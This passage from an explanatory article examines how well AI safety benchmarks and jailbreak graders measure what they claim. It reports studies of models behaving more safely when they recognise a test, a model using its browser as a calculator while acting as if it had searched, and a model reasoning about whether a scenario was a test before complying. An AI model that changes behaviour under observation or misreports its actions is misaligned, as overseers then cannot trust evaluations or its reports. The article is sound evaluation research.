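Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with three outside measures: success on customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safety under jailbreaks. They adjusted for a capability score based on MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA.

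| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent robustness, adjusted | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm safety, adjusted | −0.23 | 0.13 | **0.72** |

The 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is based on 19 models and has a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Measured capability can't explain much of it, since capability correlated only 0.08 with jailbreak safety. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm through tools and the jailbreak test in text. The team therefore treats the result as convergent evidence that the two measure the same thing, not as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Both tests also use judge models from OpenAI, which may contribute to the agreement.

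AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.59 lower, which might count as discriminant evidence, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.00 to 1.10 when the team allows for related models. The 0.72 correlation also depends on which models completed the tests. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, that correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

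Compared with *Safetywashing*, the audit suggests that the link between capability and safety varies with the models and the test. When the team added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16, and its correlation with jailbreak safety went from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change is statistically clear, but a capability correlation from 2024 may no longer hold.

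### Models from the same developer

The usual formulas for a correlation's uncertainty treat each model as independent evidence. Models from one developer often share training data, architecture and safety training, so testing a second one adds less information than testing a model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) reports a similar pattern on safety tasks.

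Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models, four from each of five developers, on two safety metrics, and scores of models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each metric. If the two metrics are unrelated, the variance of the sample correlation between them is about 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.5 times what it would be with 20 independent models, so the sample provides about as much information about that correlation as eight independent models would.

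Resampling by developer accounts for this. The evaluator draws developers at random with replacement, includes all the models from each one drawn, and recalculates the correlation. The spread of results over many draws shows how much the correlation depends on which developers were in the study. For AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, Wang and colleagues had only eight developers, so they could calculate the correlation for every possible draw, which produced the interval from 0.17 to 0.97. A standard formula that treats the 19 models as independent would give roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

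An interval based on eight developers is rough, and grouping by developer misses some relationships between models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models are highly correlated even across developers.

Counting several results from each model can also make a sample look larger than it is. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and attack success across the 100 combinations. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03. The original correlation therefore came from overall differences between the ten models and between the ten languages. There was almost no sign that a given model was safer in the languages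 it handled unusually well.

### What a non-significant correlation can show

After the adjustment for capability, none of the audit's safety scores had a statistically significant correlation with task success. It would be easy to conclude that they measure something separate from the ability to complete tasks, but the study was too small to support this. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true correlation that a study would have a given chance, usually 80 percent, of finding significant. For n independent models and the usual 5 percent threshold, it is approximately

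r = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With 18 models, this gives tanh(0.72) = 0.62, the figure that Wang and colleagues report. The study would therefore miss a true correlation of 0.4 more often than not, and finding one reliably would take about 47 independent models. The audit's interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to 0.23, which includes both no relationship and a strong negative one.

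An evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that two scores are nearly unrelated. The evaluator chooses the largest correlation that would be negligible, such as 0.3 in either direction, and checks whether the whole confidence interval falls inside those limits. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, used this test on a correlation of 0.10 between the intensity of five models' safety training and a gap in their answers. The interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, which was too wide to establish either a relationship or its absence.

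Showing that two scores are nearly unrelated takes many more models than showing that two constructs are distinct. To show distinctness under Rönkkö and Cho's definition, an evaluator only has to rule out corrected correlations close to 1 or −1. If the true correlation is zero, an evaluator needs about 90 independent models for an 80 percent chance of confirming that it lies within 0.3 of zero. The audit's largest panel had 41 models from 12 developers.

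## Checking metrics against human labels and actual outcomes

Testing more models gives a more precise estimate of the correlation between two metrics, but it cannot reveal an error that both share. To find such an error, evaluators need evidence other than automated scores. They can have people label individual replies, check whether a score predicts which attacks succeed, or compare test results with what a model does after release.

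### Human labels

In September 2026, Mu compared six automated jailbreak evaluators with human labels: HarmBench's classifier, the judge prompts from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, and two newer methods, JADES and JailMeter. JADES splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them. All the evaluators except HarmBench's classifier used the same judge model, so differences among those five come from their procedures.

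The first dataset contains 400 replies from four models, including refusals. Three annotators labeled each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial success as success. JADES did best, with 92.3 percent accuracy, an F1 of 92.5 percent and a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. StrongREJECT reached 89.5 percent accuracy and HarmBench 88.3 percent. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1, at 81.2 percent.

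The second dataset contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals. Humans labeled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks and 257 as failures. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | F1 | Successes found (of 73) | False alarms (of 257) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 89.3% | 67 | 10 |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 85.0% | 65 | 15 |
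| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 69.6% | 55 | 30 |

JailbreakBench's accuracy was 85.5 percent, only modestly higher than the 77.9 percent that a judge would get by calling every reply a failed jailbreak. JailbreakBench's precision was 64.7 percent, so more than a third of the jailbreaks it reported had failed.

Mu attributes the lower precision and F1 on the second dataset partly to the imbalance between successes and failures and partly to the ambiguity of replies that are not refusals. The imbalance alone could explain the lower scores. About 53 percent of the replies in the first dataset count as successes, compared with 22 percent in the second. If JailbreakBench had made errors at the same rates on the first dataset as on the second, its F1 on the first would have been 81 percent, almost exactly what it scored. Leaving out refusals therefore makes the task harder, if only because it makes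 successes rarer.

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators test a robust model. If only 2 percent of attacks on it succeed, a judge with these error rates would be right about only about 12 percent of the jailbreaks it reports. A published precision figure therefore doesn't apply to a model with a different attack success rate.

JADES introduced the first dataset, and JailMeter introduced the second. A team may build the same assumptions about what counts as success into its evaluator and its labels, which would favor that evaluator on its own dataset. This cannot explain why JADES also came first on JailMeter's dataset, though both teams might share assumptions that others would reject.

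Human labels depend on a definition as much as automated scores do. Because Mu counted partial success as success, an evaluator designed to detect only complete instructions would be marked as less accurate even if it applied its own definition perfectly. The annotators of the first dataset also sometimes disagreed (their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect), so some apparent evaluator errors may be labeling errors.

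### Graders that merge evasion and compliance

High overall agreement can hide a grader's failure to recognize the one kind of reply that matters most. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, asked eight language models to sort replies to jailbreaks into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Every grader received the same replies and the same rubric. These are the counts from five of them on 900 replies by Gemma 3 12B:

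| Grader | Refusal | Evasion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 |

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader on 78.0 percent of the replies but labeled none of them as compliance, so a developer who used it to measure compliance would have reported an attack success rate of zero. Of the 128 replies that the reference grader labeled as compliance, Llama labeled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. Agreement was still high because most replies were refusals. A grader that answered "refusal" every time would have agreed on 71.6 percent.

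The rubric probably contributes to this, because it describes evasion as a reply that drifts into fiction, role play or general education without harmful detail, and many attacks ask for harmful content in those forms. The reference grader found 26 compliant replies from a second model to attacks that used fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of them as compliance, while gpt-oss-20b labeled all 26 as compliance. Bin Safi found the same problem in four graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but didn't test binary rubrics, classifiers trained for the task, or prompts that ask the grader to reason first.

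An evaluator can often catch this failure without human labels by counting the replies a grader puts in each class. A grader that labels 180 replies as evasions and none as compliance needs a manual check.

The reference grader may itself have missed some compliant replies. Human annotators, using slightly different categories, put the compliance rate for Gemma's replies at 28.2 percent, compared with the grader's 14.9 percent on the same sample. After weighting, the sample had an effective size of only about 33 replies, so the difference is a rough estimate. The annotators agreed with the grader on fewer than half of the replies it had labeled evasive.

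Decisions about the rubric also changed the results. A model asked how to steal payment-card data might instead explain how to protect it. Bin Safi classified such replies as evasions, not refusals, which raised the share of non-refusals on one set by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other decisions made after the first round of labeling, this raised the share from 42.3 to 58.7 percent. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8 to 22.0 percent, because the decisions concerned the line between refusal and evasion.

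### Harmful requests and successful attacks

Some safety scores judge a request before the model replies. Researchers usually validate them by showing that they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a developer may then use them to block jailbreaks. This validation tests whether a score detects harmful intent in the request, but whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on what the model writes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests discriminant validity by checking whether a score that is valid for detecting harmful intent also predicts jailbreak success.

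Their score came from attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. They trained the score to separate harmful from harmless requests. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and prepared a plain and a reworded version of each. They used the same five families of rewording in both groups, so the score couldn't identify harmful requests by the rewording alone. Llama answered the original text of each prompt, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

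The team measured the results by AUROC, another name for the AUC that Desai and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the score had to rank | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful above harmless requests, plain | 0.936 |
| Harmful above harmless requests, reworded | 0.803 |
| Successful above failed attacks, among 100 reworded harmful requests | 0.220 |

Rewording harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27 percent, but lowered their harmfulness scores. When a reworded request that failed to get a harmful answer was paired with one that succeeded, the failed request was scored as more harmful in 78 percent of pairs.

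One plausible reason is that the model refuses requests it represents as harmful. An attack that hides its purpose well would then lower the score and also get an answer. Luo and colleagues favor a similar explanation but treat it as a hypothesis.

Because of this reversal, a filter with a threshold meant to block 5 percent of harmless requests stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. It still blocked successful attacks about 2.6 times as often as harmless requests, so an evaluator who mixed harmless requests into the test might conclude that the score predicts success. The reversal appears only when the comparison is limited to harmful requests.

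Luo and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Four other signals from inside the model gave outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248, so the result doesn't depend on one way of reading the model. Prompt length explained only 4 percent of the score's variance. Some families of rewording succeed more often than others, but comparing requests within each family still gave an AUROC of 0.333. A score trained on outcomes from the same internal features reached 0.930, so those features contained the information needed to predict success.

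The evidence is weaker for other models. The team computed the score from each of three models and tested each version on all three, giving nine combinations. Six had intervals entirely below chance, and none had an interval entirely above it. Mistral's results were mostly near chance, but it had already complied with 68 percent of the plain harmful requests, which left few refusals for rewording to change. Qwen had only ten successes.

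The main result, an AUROC of 0.220 (95 percent interval 0.109 to 0.343), is based on 27 successes. Automated judges assigned all the outcome labels, without a blinded check by people. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27 successes, although the AUROC was again 0.220. Nobody tested whether the answers would have helped an attacker, so the outcome labels are only judgments about the text.

### Behavior after release

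Few studies have compared benchmark scores with how models behave in ordinary use, probably because only developers can see most of that behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI for its GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of benchmarks that OpenAI reports when it releases a model and that use real user prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave.

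The team tested whether the benchmarks could predict if a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common after a new model's release. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmarks predicted the direction correctly 54 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. There were probably few comparisons, since the published percentages are consistent with as few as 13.

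Their alternative, deployment simulation, was right 92 percent of the time on the same comparisons. It works in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use a judge model to count each kind of misbehavior, which gives the predicted rate.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

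The difference probably arises because prompts chosen for defeating an old model are poor predictors of where a new one will fail. A random sample of conversations also shows how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues show why this matters. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests in each of two categories, but one category makes up 1 in 1,000 user messages and the other 1 in 10,000. In a million messages, the model fails 100 times in the first category and 10 times in the second, although its benchmark scores are equal. Neither number accounts for severity, and a rarer failure could still do more harm.

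Deployment simulation has limits too. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It was more useful where rates changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. A simulation of one million conversations would also probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million.

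GPT-5 Thinking also produces the labels behind both the predictions and the outcomes. If it misses some kind of misbehavior, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can predict GPT-5 Thinking's later labels, which is evidence about real misbehavior only to the extent that those labels are correct.

Outside researchers can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared five OpenAI models on 18 kinds of misbehavior. The models' rankings on WildChat correlated 0.57 on average with their rankings in real use. Predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

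Sheahan and Carroll also compared an overall WildChat score for 11 models from several developers with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings correlated at 0.973. The researchers warn that both methods may be measuring a general factor of safety and quality, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about high-stakes behavior. The 0.973 is not directly comparable with the 0.57, which came from five models by one developer, because those five differ less from each other than the 11 do. Still, builders could easily have presented the higher figure as validation, even though only the 0.57 involves behavior in real use.

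### When a model recognizes the test

Benchmark results may also fail to predict how models behave in real use because models can tell the two settings apart. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The groups included tests of coding, mathematics and scheming, but no standard set of harmful requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* partly fills that gap by showing that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B correctly recognized current safety evaluations as tests.

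If models behave differently when they recognize a test, the change could affect every benchmark at once. For example, if every model were 10 percentage points safer in tests than in use, the correlations between benchmarks would stay the same, but every benchmark would overstate safety by 10 points.

If models differ in how much they change, the correlations rise. The trait-method equation can include this as one more term:

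x = λT + γM + δR + e

R is how much more safely a model behaves when it recognizes a test, and δ is the strength of R's effect on the score. If R is unrelated to the traits and methods, it raises every correlation in the matrix by δ², because every benchmark score contains R. The table adds this effect to the earlier invented case with weak method effects (λ = 0.7, γ = 0.3, and traits that correlate 0.3).

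| | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of test recognition (δ = 0) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Strong effect (δ = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The second row still meets all four of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, and its agreement between methods looks much better. Sound measures of traits that correlate at 0.54 would produce the same matrix. An evaluator who accepted that explanation would conclude that each score correlates at 0.86 with its trait, when the true correlation is 0.70.

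Adding specialists wouldn't solve this problem, although it did when the problem was an apologetic tone. The specialists would read replies that the models wrote during a test, so their ratings would also contain R. The evaluator needs at least one set of replies that the models wrote without recognizing a test. Deployment simulation comes fairly close to providing this, since its rates on three measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

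It is much less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Some of the drop may therefore come from any reminder that the answer matters. Phrase matching missed nearly all of these effects, finding one significant effect among 140 combinations of model and framing, while a judge model found 21.

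The same cue can also change models' behavior in opposite directions. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a notice that safety researchers would review the reply lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate on harmful requests by about 34 percentage points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 22 points. A benchmark that gave such cues could reverse the ranking of two models. One explanation for worse behavior under observation, proposed in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), is that models may act out the misconduct they infer researchers expect.

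Compliance also seems to depend on the kind of test a model's reasoning describes. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety.

Comparisons based on what models happen to write in their reasoning are hard to interpret. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control in simulation, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. An obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and prompt a refusal, which would produce this difference even if suspicion had no effect. The researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated test, decided that it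 was probably expected to do the task, and did it.

Researchers have changed a model's internal activity to test whether recognizing an evaluation makes it behave more safely. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. This suggests that recognizing tests had made the model safer, though the same features might also affect behavior in other ways.

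Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found such an overlap in the open model QwQ-32B (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). They fixed the activation of neurons associated with talk of being tested at its usual level for other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less, but the drop in mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals. When the team preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly supports refusal, about half of the fall disappeared. An intervention aimed at evaluation awareness can therefore weaken refusal directly.

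Adjusting for a model's awareness of being tested, as evaluators do for length or capability, requires a measure of that awareness, and the available measures barely agree with one another. Nayan and colleagues found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs of measures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared an internal signal of testing with what six open models wrote about being tested, prompt by prompt. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, although the models rarely mentioned tests, which left little variation to correlate. Adjusting for either measure could leave most of the effect of awareness in place. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.
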